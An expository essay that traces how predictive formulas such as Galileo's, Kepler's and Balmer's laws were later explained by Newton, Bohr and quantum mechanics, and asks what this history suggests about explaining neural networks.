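# When unexplained formulas were explained by new mathematics, and what that history says about neural networks

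## What is an unexplained formula, and what would count as explaining it?

An unexplained formula gives correct predictions, but nobody can derive it from anything more general. Boyle's law for gases, Snell's law for the bending of light, Ohm's law for electric current and Planck's law for the glow of hot bodies all began as regularities in measurements, and physicists found the reasons later. Neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, also show regularities that nobody can yet derive. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite the physical laws as a reason to expect that theory will explain these regularities too.

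Some researchers have the more specific hope that networks look opaque because the right mathematics for describing them is still missing. The mathematician Terence Tao has expressed a mild version of this view. As gentic.news summarises it, mathematics has strong theories of pure noise and of perfectly structured data, but no mature theory of what lies between, such as human language. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sheer complexity instead. Some cases in the history of science seem to support the hope. How strongly they support it depends on what was missing in each case before the explanation was found, and on what one counts as an explanation.

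### Falling bodies as a worked case

A body that starts from rest falls a distance s = ½gt² in time t, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. This formula, Galileo's law, is a *predictive regularity*, meaning a formula, pattern or method that gives correct results on cases nobody used to fit it. If we measure g by timing a drop from one floor of a tower, the formula predicts how long a drop from another floor will take. The law was also *unexplained* when Galileo published it in 1638, because he had no way to derive the value of g.

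Newton supplied the derivation in 1687. In modern notation, a body of mass M pulls on a body of mass m at distance r with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant. The acceleration is the force divided by m, so it doesn't depend on m. At the Earth's surface, a distance R from the centre, the acceleration is GM/R², which is Galileo's g. An *explanation* is a derivation of this sort, from a more general theory, that also shows where the formula fails and predicts something new. The *gap* is the number of years between the first accurate statement of a regularity and its accepted explanation. For free fall, the gap was 49 years if we count to Newton's publication, and longer if we count until his critics on the Continent accepted his theory.

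A *formalism* is a system of mathematical objects and rules for stating and solving a class of problems. Calculus, for example, lets people calculate an object's path from a rule for its acceleration at each instant, even when the acceleration changes from place to place.

*Justification*, as distinct from explanation, is a rigorous proof that a method already in use gives correct results. Astronomers after Newton computed planetary positions with great success by adding up the terms of long series. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* (Gallavotti, 2008) recounts how Henri Poincaré showed that these series in general do not converge, so adding more terms need not bring the sum closer to any value. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov resolved much of the puzzle. He proved that when the disturbing forces are small, motions of the kind the astronomers had assumed do exist for most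 choices of frequencies, and that convergent series describe them, although the theorem does not apply directly to the actual solar system. His proof gave better grounds for trusting this way of calculating, but it did not add to the explanation of why planets attract one another.

### Three tests

The definition of explanation contains three tests: derivation, limits and new predictions. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) sets out the philosopher Carl Hempel's influential account of derivation, which treats an explanation as a deductive argument from general laws and particular facts. For example, a stuck jar lid loosens in warm water because metal expands more than glass (a law), and the lid is metal and the jar is glass (facts). The conclusion can itself be a law. Galileo's law follows from Newton's mechanics and his law of gravitation, given the Earth's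 mass and radius.

Explaining a formula takes more than deriving it, though. Galileo's law also follows from the statement "Galileo's law and Ohm's law are both true", but that statement doesn't explain why Galileo's law holds.

Hempel gives the test of limits in a footnote, where he notes that deriving a law from a theory usually shows that the law holds only within a certain range, and only approximately even there. For example, Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, because gravity gets stronger as a body nears the Earth's centre. Over a fall of 100 metres, the acceleration changes by about three parts in 100,000, far too little for Galileo to notice. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already made the same point about Newton's theory and Kepler's laws of planetary orbits. So "derivation" is used loosely here to mean that the theory yields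 a corrected formula and the size of the error in the old one.

Carnap (1966) argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* that a theory's value lies mostly in predicting new laws. A theory that yields none, he said, is logically equivalent to the list of laws already known, which rules out the Galileo-and-Ohm trick. Newton's theory passes this test easily. Putting the Moon's mass and radius into GM/R² gives 1.6 metres per second squared, which nobody could have learned by dropping balls on Earth. Carnap credits general relativity with accounting for the drift of Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had known of that anomaly since 1859. "New" therefore has to cover facts that people already knew but did not use in building the theory, and philosophers still argue over how much credit a theory deserves for explaining them.

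Carnap also distinguished laws that describe from theories that explain. Suppose that someone finds that an iron bar expands when heated, then that all iron does, then all metals, then all solid bodies. Each law is broader than the last, but they all concern only lengths and temperatures, which anyone can measure. Generalizing in this way never introduces the term "molecule". A theory of molecules has to be proposed as a hypothesis, with what Carnap called correspondence rules to connect it to measurements. One such rule is that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. If he is right, finding more regularities does not by itself lead to an explanation of those already known.

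Other philosophers object that this picture leaves out causes. Hempel, in *Two Models of Scientific Explanation* (1962), conceded that deriving one law from a broader one is not causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) surveys accounts that make causation central. One group of accounts, prominent in biology, looks for mechanisms, which are parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this kind of explanation is the most relevant to neural networks, since anyone who knows the parts responsible for a behaviour also knows how to change it. The three tests can accommodate this demand for causes, because a prediction of what will happen when someone alters a part counts as a new prediction.

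### Four things that can be missing

Before its explanation arrives, a regularity may lack data, a physical idea, a mathematical language or a proof.

Planetary astronomers had little data before Tycho Brahe. Terence Tao said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Brahe's observations were ten times more precise than any before them, and that Kepler needed the extra decimal place to get his results.

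Aristotle and his followers thought that bodies naturally come to rest. If they were right, a moving Earth would make everyone fall over. As Tao points out, this problem disappears once one accepts that a body in motion stays in motion. That missing idea was a claim about the physical world, and better mathematics alone would not have supplied it.

Greek astronomy is again the example of a missing mathematical language. Greek astronomers fitted the motions of the planets from observation with what Gallavotti calls almost incredible precision, but as far as anyone knows, they had no method for computing those motions from the physical positions of the bodies. They did not ask how the planets would move if Jupiter's orbit were twice as wide, a question that became routine after Newton and calculus.

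A proof was what the planetary series lacked until Kolmogorov.

Of the four, only a missing language matches the hope about neural networks. Actual cases tend to involve more than one of the four. For example, Newton brought both a physical idea and new mathematics to the same problem, so deciding which of them supplied the explanation takes some care.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each of a thousand labels. It does this in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the *weights*, adds some constants, and applies a simple further step such as replacing every negative number with zero. The layer's outputs are its *activations*, which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once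 the network is trained. A layer of 100 units, or "neurons", produces 100 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 100-dimensional space (Jang, *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*). The weights and activations together are the network's *internals*.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers start from random values and choose a *loss*, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples. A computer then repeats one update many times:

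θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small step size. Each step moves the weights a little way downhill, hence the name *gradient descent*. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the right answer is the word that occurs in the text. According to Quanta Magazine, after one update, a model given the same sentence again produces slightly better probabilities and a slightly lower loss.

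Modern language models use a design called the *transformer*, whose layers also calculate how much each word in a passage should draw on the others. None of this takes advanced mathematics. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, uses only straightforward ideas from information theory, probability and optimisation. The individual operations are understood, so anyone who suspects a missing formalism must mean one for what the trained weights do together.

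*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a trained network by finding the parts and algorithms inside it. One of its simplest tools is the *linear probe*. A researcher records the activations a for many inputs and fits a linear function w·a + b to some quantity, such as the share of French words in a text. If the function also predicts the quantity on new inputs, the researcher can read that quantity from the activations. But the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to alter the activations and see how the output changes.

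### The law about networks and the network itself

The unexplained formula could be either of two quite different things. One is a law about networks, such as a *scaling law*, a power law that relates a network's error to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used to train it. Much like Boyle's law, a scaling law relates a few measured quantities using a few fitted constants. So far, no one has found a general derivation of the exponents in scaling laws.

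The other object is the trained network, f(x; θ), which predicts well and may contain billions of constants, all of them known. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a reversal of the usual order of science. Physicists look for a formalism to fit what they observe, while interpretability researchers start with a complete formal description and run experiments to make sense of it. They want a much shorter description that still accounts for the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that shortness is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

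Explaining a formula may not explain the details of the system it describes. The kinetic theory of gases explains Boyle's law, but the path of any particular molecule remains unknown. Similarly, a derivation of the scaling exponents might not explain how a particular language model works.

### Epicycles

Astronomers had an object of the second kind, a flexible formula with many fitted constants, some two thousand years ago. The Moon moves against the stars at an uneven speed, and the planets sometimes even reverse direction. Greek astronomers reproduced these motions with circles riding on circles. The body travels round a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels round a larger one, the *deferent*. If complex numbers stand for positions in the plane, the theory of the Moon due to Hipparchus is

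z(t) = R e^{iω₀t} + r e^{−i(ω₁−ω₀)t}

where R and r are the radii of the two circles, and ω₀ and ω₁ are angular speeds. According to Gallavotti, this was good enough for eclipses and somewhat wrong around half moon. Ptolemy repaired it with further devices, and his full system of the heavens used 43 basic circular motions.

Each term in the formula describes a point moving around a circle at constant speed, and a sum of such terms is a Fourier series. By Fourier's theorem, such a sum can match any smooth periodic path as closely as we like, given enough circles. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) illustrates this with a lion-shaped curve, which the sums approximate more closely as the highest frequency rises from 3 to 40. The same method could have fitted the planets under many different laws of motion, so the good fit was weak evidence about which law they follow.

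Epicycles were a predictive regularity, since the scheme gave future positions once the radii and speeds had been fixed from old observations. But it does badly on the three tests. Nobody could derive the radii from anything else, and nothing in the scheme indicated where it would break down. Ptolemy's circles for the Moon, taken literally, also give a new prediction that is wrong. They imply that the Moon's distance varies so much that its apparent size would visibly swell and shrink, which it does not.

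Gallavotti notes that several arrangements of circles give the same motion, and that in an Earth-centred system one can enlarge or shrink all the circles of one planet together without changing where it appears in the sky. This freedom hid the fact that, with the Sun at the centre and the orbits taken as circles, the epicycle of every outer planet has the same radius, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), a theoretical analysis of early modern planetary models, found that circular models with one or two extra epicycles could have met the accuracy of Brahe's data, so greater precision would not have forced astronomers to abandon circles.

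Large networks are flexible in a comparable way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that they can memorise randomised data without ever learning to generalise, so a low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a network has found structure in the data. Correct answers on new inputs are better evidence, because they suggest that the data have structure and that the weights capture some of it. Epicycles likewise worked because planetary motions are very close to combinations of steady rotations. Finding that kind of reason from the fitted numbers can still be very hard. Gallavotti imagines a scientist as able as Copernicus who finds a copy of the American Astronomical Almanac a thousand years from now, after some great disaster. Its tables are superbly accurate, and astronomers computed them from a known theory, but Gallavotti thinks it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to derive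 even Kepler's laws directly from them.

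## How did Kepler's orbits and Balmer's spectral lines come to be explained?

Johannes Kepler worked out his laws of planetary motion from tables of positions. Gallavotti thinks a future astronomer with nothing but an almanac might fail at the same task. Kepler had unusually good tables, because Tycho Brahe's observations were accurate to about two minutes of arc, or about a fifteenth of the full Moon's width. Kepler also expected to find a physical cause. The full title of his *Astronomia Nova* (1609), as the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) translates it, begins "New Astronomy Based upon Causes, or Celestial Physics".

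### Eight minutes of arc

Kepler concentrated on Mars. Wisdom Homeschooling's *Brahe and Kepler* reprints his complaint that in 1593 the planet was nearly five degrees from its position in the standard tables.

Kepler began with an improved version of the ancient method. He assumed that Mars moves on a circle with the Sun somewhat off centre, at an uneven speed that would look steady from a third point, the *equant*. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, on the website Kepler's Discovery, describes how he worked out the circle from four observations by trial and error, a process he said he went through at least seventy times. The finished model matched twelve observations to within two minutes of arc, which was as precisely as anyone could measure at the time.

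Kepler rejected it anyway, because it disagreed with the distances from Mars to the Sun that he had computed separately. When he moved the centre of the circle to halfway between the Sun and the equant, the distances improved, but the directions were now off by as much as eight minutes. Ptolemy had claimed to be accurate only to within ten minutes, but Kepler trusted Brahe's observations too much to ignore an error of eight. He later wrote that these eight minutes had "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy". His first model had predicted the directions of Mars almost perfectly with the wrong orbit, and he discovered the mistake only by checking the distances as well.

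In modern terms, the laws he arrived at are:

1. Each planet moves on an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun.
3. The square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its mean distance r from the Sun, or T² = kr³, with the same k for every planet.

Kepler published his third law in 1619. If we measure time in years and distance in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the law's constant, k, is 1. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its period should be the square root of 5.2³, or 11.9 years, which matches the observed period.

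The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* argues that Kepler's three laws were not yet universally accepted when Newton explained them, contrary to what textbooks often say. Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and only Kepler's and Jeremiah Horrocks's used the area law. Kepler's own rules were sometimes off by about eight arcminutes, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, which was as large as the error that had made him give up circular orbits. Everyone used ellipses, but the short axis of Mars's orbit is only 0.4 percent shorter than the long one, so the ellipse might have been just a convenient approximation. Astronomers were mostly asking which method to prefer. Newton's theory explained Kepler's laws, and to a large extent it also singled them out from their rivals.

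### From the third law to an inverse-square force

A planet on a circle of radius r with period T has speed v = 2πr/T. A body moving round a circle accelerates towards the centre at v²/r, so its acceleration is

a = 4π²r/T²

Substituting the third law, T² = kr³, gives

a = 4π²/(kr²)

The acceleration is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Newton noticed this between 1665 and 1667, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*. After Christiaan Huygens published the theory of circular motion in 1673, anyone who took Kepler's third law seriously could make the same calculation.

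The result can be checked by comparing the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from Earth's centre. If the pull that accelerates a stone at 9.8 metres per second squared weakens with the square of the distance, it should accelerate the Moon at 9.8/60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's acceleration calculated from its distance and its period of 27.3 days, using 4π²r/T², is also 0.0027.

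But planets do not move in exact circles. Robert Hooke in 1679 and Edmond Halley in 1684 asked Newton what path a body would follow under an inverse-square pull. In November 1684 Newton sent Halley a nine-page tract with the answer. The path is an ellipse with the source of the pull at one focus, provided the body is not moving too fast.

A key step was Newton's proof that Kepler's area law holds if and only if the force on a planet always points to the Sun. The law says that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. With no force acting on it, a planet would move in a straight line and cover equal lengths in equal times. Lines drawn from the Sun to the ends of these lengths make triangles with equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal. If the planet gets a brief tug towards the Sun at the end of one interval, its next position shifts parallel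 to the line that joined it to the Sun at the moment of the tug. With that line as the base, the next triangle has the same height as it would have had without the tug, and so the same area. A sideways tug would change the area. Newton then let the intervals shrink until the tugs became a continuous pull.

The ellipse was less informative. An ellipse with the force directed to a focus requires an inverse-square law, but if the force points to the centre instead, it must grow in proportion to the distance. In a nearly circular orbit the foci are close to the centre, so a roughly elliptical path is poor evidence for either law. Newton had a better test. If the force varies as r^q and the orbit is nearly circular, then

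q = (180°/θ)² − 3

where θ is the angle, seen from the Sun, between the planet's farthest and nearest points. An orbit that keeps its direction in space has θ = 180° and therefore q = −2. A small departure from −2 would make the orbit turn slowly, and after several revolutions astronomers would notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conclusion, unlike the one from the ellipse, survives when the data are only approximately right.

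### The moving Sun

Newton's tract of 1684 treated the centre of attraction as fixed. He had not yet formulated the concept of mass, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* explain, so he did not yet have the law of gravity. In the finished book, *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, he observed that a fixed centre hardly exists in nature, because attraction is always mutual. Two bodies that attract each other both turn about their common centre of gravity.

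This changes Kepler's third law. The Sun, of mass M, gives a planet an acceleration GM/r². The planet, of mass m, gives the Sun an acceleration Gm/r² in the opposite direction. Relative to the Sun, the planet therefore accelerates at G(M + m)/r². Setting this equal to 4π²r/T² gives

T² = 4π²r³/(G(M + m))

Kepler's k differs slightly from planet to planet. Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass, so its period of nearly twelve years is about two days shorter than that of a tiny planet at the same distance. The planets also pull on one another. In a revision of the tract, Newton wrote that a planet "traces a fresh orbit" each time it goes round, and that he doubted whether anyone could calculate the combined motions exactly.

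Newton's theory thus gives Kepler's laws in a corrected form and shows where they fail, so it meets the tests of derivation and limits. It also made new predictions, including that surface gravity changes with latitude by a calculable amount and that planets depart from Kepler's ellipses in particular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later success in accounting for those departures ended all opposition to the theory.

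Until then, the theory met plenty of opposition. Huygens accepted that an inverse-square pull holds the planets in orbit, but not that every particle of matter attracts every other, because he could see no mechanism for it. A French reviewer complained that Newton had argued as a geometer and had not yet given the physics. These critics wanted a cause that worked by parts pushing on other parts. Newton never supplied one, and people came to accept the theory without it.

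### How much new mathematics did Newton need?

Newton needed less mathematics than the usual story suggests. After the definitions and the laws of motion, the first section of the *Principia* sets out his "method of first and last ratios", a way of finding the value that a ratio approaches as two lengths or areas shrink to nothing. This is the idea of a limit, and the argument about areas depends on it. The rest of the book is mostly geometry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its mathematics could not represent acceleration as a quantity in its own right. The equation F = ma does not appear in the book, and Newton measured a force by how far it shifted a body from its straight path.

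The symbolic calculus became more important afterwards. Jacob Hermann wrote the second law of motion in that form in 1716, and Leonhard Euler did so in the 1740s. Newton's theory seemed at first to give only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, and the discrepancy was large enough to cast doubt on the inverse-square law. Alexis Clairaut resolved it in 1749 by carrying the calculation further than Newton had.

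Gottfried Leibniz had already published his own calculus when he derived an inverse-square attraction for planets on ellipses in 1689, but the right mathematics did not lead him to the right physics. His theory had a swirling fluid carrying the planets round. Newton failed in a similar way in the second book of the *Principia*, where he treated the resistance of air and water as a sum of terms, each proportional to some power of the speed, and looked for the powers by experiment. His mathematics was as good there as in the chapters on orbits. But fluid resistance does not split into separate contributions in that way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that all he achieved was "merely a curve-fit".

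Kepler's laws, then, went unexplained mainly because the physics was missing: inertia, a force towards the Sun, mass, and the idea that attraction is mutual. Missing mathematics was also part of the problem, since Newton needed a theory of limits and largely built it himself. Brahe's data helped Kepler find the laws but could not have explained them.

### A formula for four lines

A glowing gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which appear through a prism as bright lines. Each element has its own set. By the 1880s physicists had measured many of these *spectral lines* very accurately without knowing what produced them. Several physicists looked for harmonics, like the overtones of a string, and found none. In 1882 the physicist Arthur Schuster, quoted by the historian Mike Sutton in Chemistry World, compared the problem to working out the shape of a bell from its sound.

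Johann Balmer, who taught mathematics at a girls' school in Basel, was 60 when he published a formula for hydrogen in 1885. Starting from Anders Ångström's measurements of four lines, Balmer found that their wavelengths were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). These fractions have no obvious pattern until one writes the second as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32. The numerators are then 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. In modern symbols,

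λ = B·m²/(m² − 4), with B = 3645.6 Å

| m | m²/(m² − 4) | Formula (Å) | Measured (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 |
| 4 | 16/12 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 |
| 6 | 36/32 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 |
| 7 | 49/45 | 3969.65 | 3969 |

The largest error in the first four rows is about one part in 40,000. Balmer knew of no fifth line when he calculated the last row, and he wondered whether the formula might fail there. Eduard Hagenbach, a colleague at the University of Basel, told him that astronomers had measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet. The measured wavelengths were all close to those given by the formula, though usually slightly shorter. Balmer attributed the differences to the well-known disagreements between observers, and said that only further observation could show whether the formula held for higher values of m.

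Balmer offered no physical reason for his formula. He guessed that a more general law would replace the 4 with n² and keep the same B, and he noted that nobody had ever seen the lines for n = 3. For n = 3 and m = 4, this formula predicts a line at 8,333 Å, but the first line of the real series, which Friedrich Paschen found in 1908, is near 18,750 Å.

The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg found the right generalisation around 1890. He worked with the reciprocal of the wavelength, the number of waves in a unit of length, and plotted it against whole numbers for the lines of many elements. For hydrogen his formula is

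1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

where n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers and n₂ is the larger. With n₁ = 2 this is Balmer's formula rearranged, and R = 4/B, or about 1.097 × 10⁷ per metre, as Thomsen (2008) explains in *The Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*. The two formulas agree on every line that Balmer had fitted and differ on the other series. Turning the wavelengths upside down added no physics, but it made the correct extension easy to see and Balmer's look unnatural. Rydberg also found that nearly the same R served for other elements. As with the planets, there were competitors. Heinrich Kayser and Carl Runge had their own formulas and maintained that these were more accurate.

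### How Bohr derived the constant

Nobody could have derived R in 1885, whatever mathematics they knew. Niels Bohr's 1913 derivation uses the mass and charge of the electron, a particle J. J. Thomson identified in 1897, and the constant h, which Max Planck introduced in 1900. It also assumes that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus, as Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911. Bohr was already trying to combine Rutherford's atom with Planck's constant when a colleague, Hans Marius Hansen, told him about the spectral formulas. According to *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (2012), Bohr realised only in March 1913 that his theory had to include spectral lines.

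By the accepted laws of electricity, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate, lose energy and spiral inwards, so the atom Bohr started from should not exist. In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913), he simply assumed that in certain orbits, called *stationary states*, the electron does not radiate. When it drops from one stationary state to another, it emits the energy difference, hν, as light of a single frequency ν.

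Bohr gave more than one derivation of the constant. The most revealing of them starts from Rydberg's formula. Let W be the energy needed to pull the electron right out of an orbit. The formula comes out correctly if W = A/n² for the n-th state, where A is an unknown constant. A drop from state N to state N − 1 then gives light of frequency

ν = (A/h)·(1/(N−1)² − 1/N²) ≈ 2A/(hN³) for large N

The electric pull of the nucleus is an inverse-square force, so the electron obeys Kepler's third law. In terms of W, its number of revolutions per second, f, satisfies

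f² = 2W³/(π²me⁴) = 2A³/(π²me⁴N⁶)

where m and e are the electron's mass and charge. Physicists knew that the old theory works well for slow vibrations, and in that theory an electron emits light at the frequency at which it revolves. So Bohr required ν and f to agree when N is very large. N cancels, leaving

A = 2π²me⁴/h²

The frequency constant in the spectrum is A/h, which Bohr calculated as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The measured value was 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He considered the difference to be within the uncertainty in e, m and h.

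Bohr assumed the form of the formula and derived its constant. He had no deeper reason for choosing W = A/n² than that it reproduced the known spectrum. He noticed that for circular orbits the rule is equivalent to requiring the electron's angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) to be a whole-number multiple of h/2π, which is how textbooks usually introduce it. But he wrote that there could be "no question of a mechanical foundation" for his calculations.

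His model also indicated when lines would be missing. An orbit's diameter grows as n², so an atom in the state n = 33 is over a thousand times as wide as an ordinary one and fits only in a very thin gas. This would explain why physicists had seen 12 of Balmer's lines in the laboratory while astronomers had seen 33. Kragh (2013) recounts in *The many faces of the Bohr atom* that radio astronomers detected hydrogen in states near n = 100 in interstellar space in 1965, and that later observations reached n = 350.

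### Helium and the moving nucleus

The most impressive test concerned lines that everyone had assigned to the wrong element. In the 1890s the Harvard Observatory reported a new series of lines in the star ζ Puppis. The series fitted Balmer's formula if m could also take half-integer values, so the lines seemed to come from an unusual form of hydrogen. In 1912 the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced such lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. He could not produce them without helium, according to *On the Origin of the "4686" Series*, but Rydberg's theory seemed to show that they belonged to hydrogen.

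Bohr assigned them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The nucleus then has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which multiplies the constant by 4:

1/λ = 4R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²) = R(1/(n₁/2)² − 1/(n₂/2)²)

The half-integers are whole numbers divided by 2, the charge of the helium nucleus. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) reports that Evan Evans, a member of Rutherford's group, soon found the lines in pure helium.

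Fowler objected that the numbers did not quite fit. The measured ratio of the helium constant to the hydrogen constant was 4.0016, not 4, and spectroscopists could measure wavelengths far too well to dismiss the difference. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. In fact the nucleus and the electron both move about their common centre of gravity, and one corrects for this by replacing m with

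μ = m/(1 + m/M)

where M is the mass of the nucleus. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus and moves less, so the two corrections do not cancel. The ratio becomes

4 × (1 + m/M_H)/(1 + m/M_He) = 4.00163

*The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model of the atom* (Friedrich and McEachern, 2026) calls the explanation of these lines a major triumph for Bohr. It reports that when Einstein heard of the result, he said "The theory of Bohr must then be right."

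This is the correction that Newton had made to Kepler's third law. Both formulas were very accurate but slightly wrong because the heavy body in the middle moves, and in both cases the theory gave the size of the error. Rydberg's formula has no term for the nucleus, so nobody could have derived the correction from it. Fowler accepted the correction and used it in reverse to calculate that a hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, which agrees with the modern figure. The same reasoning implies that the lines of a heavier form of hydrogen should be slightly shifted, and Kragh says this prediction directly guided the discovery of deuterium in 1932.

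The other hydrogen series are weaker evidence for Bohr's theory. He expected one in the far ultraviolet and others in the infrared, and experimenters found them, but Rydberg's formula had already implied them.

### What Bohr's atom could not do

Several physicists admired the results but disliked the theory. *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)* (Kragh, 2010) quotes a letter in which Rutherford told Bohr he would have to assume that "the electron knows beforehand where it is going to stop". Paul Ehrenfest wrote that if this was the way to reach the goal, he would have to give up physics. James Jeans found the explanation of the spectra convincing, but said that the only justification for its assumptions was "the very weighty one of success".

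*Atomic Spectroscopy and Quantum Mechanics* (Kulkarni, 2023) lists three things that Bohr's model did not explain: why some lines are brighter than others, why many lines are, on close inspection, groups of lines, and why a magnetic field splits lines. Arnold Sommerfeld made progress on the last two in 1916 by allowing elliptical orbits and accounting for relativity.

Bohr's theory did worse with ordinary helium, which has only one more electron than hydrogen. Fowler had pointed out in 1913 that Bohr could not explain helium's main spectrum. Bohr first put the electrons of larger atoms on flat rings, then gave up the rings around 1920. With his assistant Hendrik Kramers he tried two circular orbits that crossed each other. None of this yielded the helium spectrum. By 1922 he had an elaborate theory of the whole periodic table, with elliptical orbits that passed through one another. Many physicists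 abroad assumed that it rested on detailed unpublished calculations, but Kramers later said that there were none.

So Bohr's model of the atom passed all three tests for hydrogen and for helium with one electron, but it failed on almost everything else. Physicists had good reason to think the explanation was incomplete.

### Heisenberg's tables

In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg stopped trying to work out where the electron is. Spectroscopists observe the frequency and brightness of lines, and each line belongs to a pair of states. Heisenberg therefore replaced the electron's position x with a table of numbers x_nm, one for each pair of states n and m. Each number determines how strongly the atom emits light when it passes between those two states.

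To do mechanics with such tables, he needed to multiply them. The energy of a vibrating particle involves x², for example. Two successive jumps, from n to m and from m to k, have frequencies that add up to the frequency of the direct jump from n to k. This suggested the rule

(xy)_nk = Σ_m x_nm y_mk

where the sum runs over all intermediate states m. The rule has an odd consequence, which is that xy and yx are usually different.

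Heisenberg gave the manuscript to Max Born, his professor at Göttingen. *Quantization is a mystery* (2012) quotes the manuscript's closing invitation to "a deeper mathematical study of the methods used here rather superficially". Born recognised the rule as matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and mathematicians had been multiplying them this way since the 1850s. Heisenberg, like most physicists of his day, had never heard of matrices, according to *A Prehistory of n-Categorical Physics* (2009). This is a clear case of *borrowed mathematics*, meaning mathematics that existed before the problem and was brought to it from elsewhere.

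Recognising the matrices helped a great deal. In matrix form, Heisenberg's condition for choosing the allowed states fixed only the diagonal entries of pq − qp, where q is position and p is momentum. Born guessed that all the other entries were zero, and he and Pascual Jordan then proved it, as *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023) relates. The result is

pq − qp = (h/2πi)·1

where i is the square root of −1 and 1 stands for the identity matrix. With this rule they could write down equations of motion for physical systems in general. By 16 November 1925 Born, Heisenberg and Jordan had completed a paper that set out most of the new mechanics. Within four months, a calculating trick for a few simple systems had become a general theory.

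### The spectrum derived twice

Wolfgang Pauli derived the hydrogen spectrum from matrix mechanics at the beginning of 1926. He used a fact about planets. Under an exact inverse-square force an orbit keeps its direction, as Newton had shown, so an arrow along the long axis of the ellipse stays constant, and so does the angular momentum L. Pauli turned the arrow into matrices. In modern form, suppose that K is the arrow multiplied by a suitable factor and ħ is h/2π. Then (L + K)/2 and (L − K)/2 each obey the matrix rules for an angular momentum, and those rules alone restrict the square of each to the values j(j + 1)ħ², where j is 0, ½, 1, 3/2 and so on. The energy E comes in through the identity

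L² + K² + ħ² = −me⁴/(2E)

The left side works out as (2j + 1)²ħ². Writing n for 2j + 1, which can be 1, 2, 3 and so on, gives

E = −me⁴/(2ħ²n²) = −2π²me⁴/(h²n²)

This is Bohr's result, but now the whole numbers come out of the algebra, whereas Bohr had put them in to match the spectrum.

Erwin Schrödinger reached the same energies within weeks by a different route. He described the electron by a wave ψ that satisfies

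−(ħ²/2m)∇²ψ − (e²/r)ψ = Eψ

where ∇²ψ measures how sharply the wave curves. Acceptable waves must stay finite and die away far from the nucleus, and for negative energies this happens only at particular values of E. The simplest is ψ = e^(−r/b), where e^ means the exponential function. For this wave, ∇²ψ = (1/b² − 2/(br))ψ. The terms in 1/r cancel only if b = ħ²/(me²), which is the radius of Bohr's smallest orbit. What remains is E = −ħ²/(2mb²), or −me⁴/(2ħ²), the energy of Bohr's lowest state.

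Schuster's comparison with a bell was more accurate than he could have known. An atom has natural vibrations, one for each allowed energy, and Schrödinger found them with much the same mathematics physicists used for strings and drums. But the frequency of a spectral line is the difference between the frequencies of two of these vibrations, so searching for harmonics among the lines was bound to fail.

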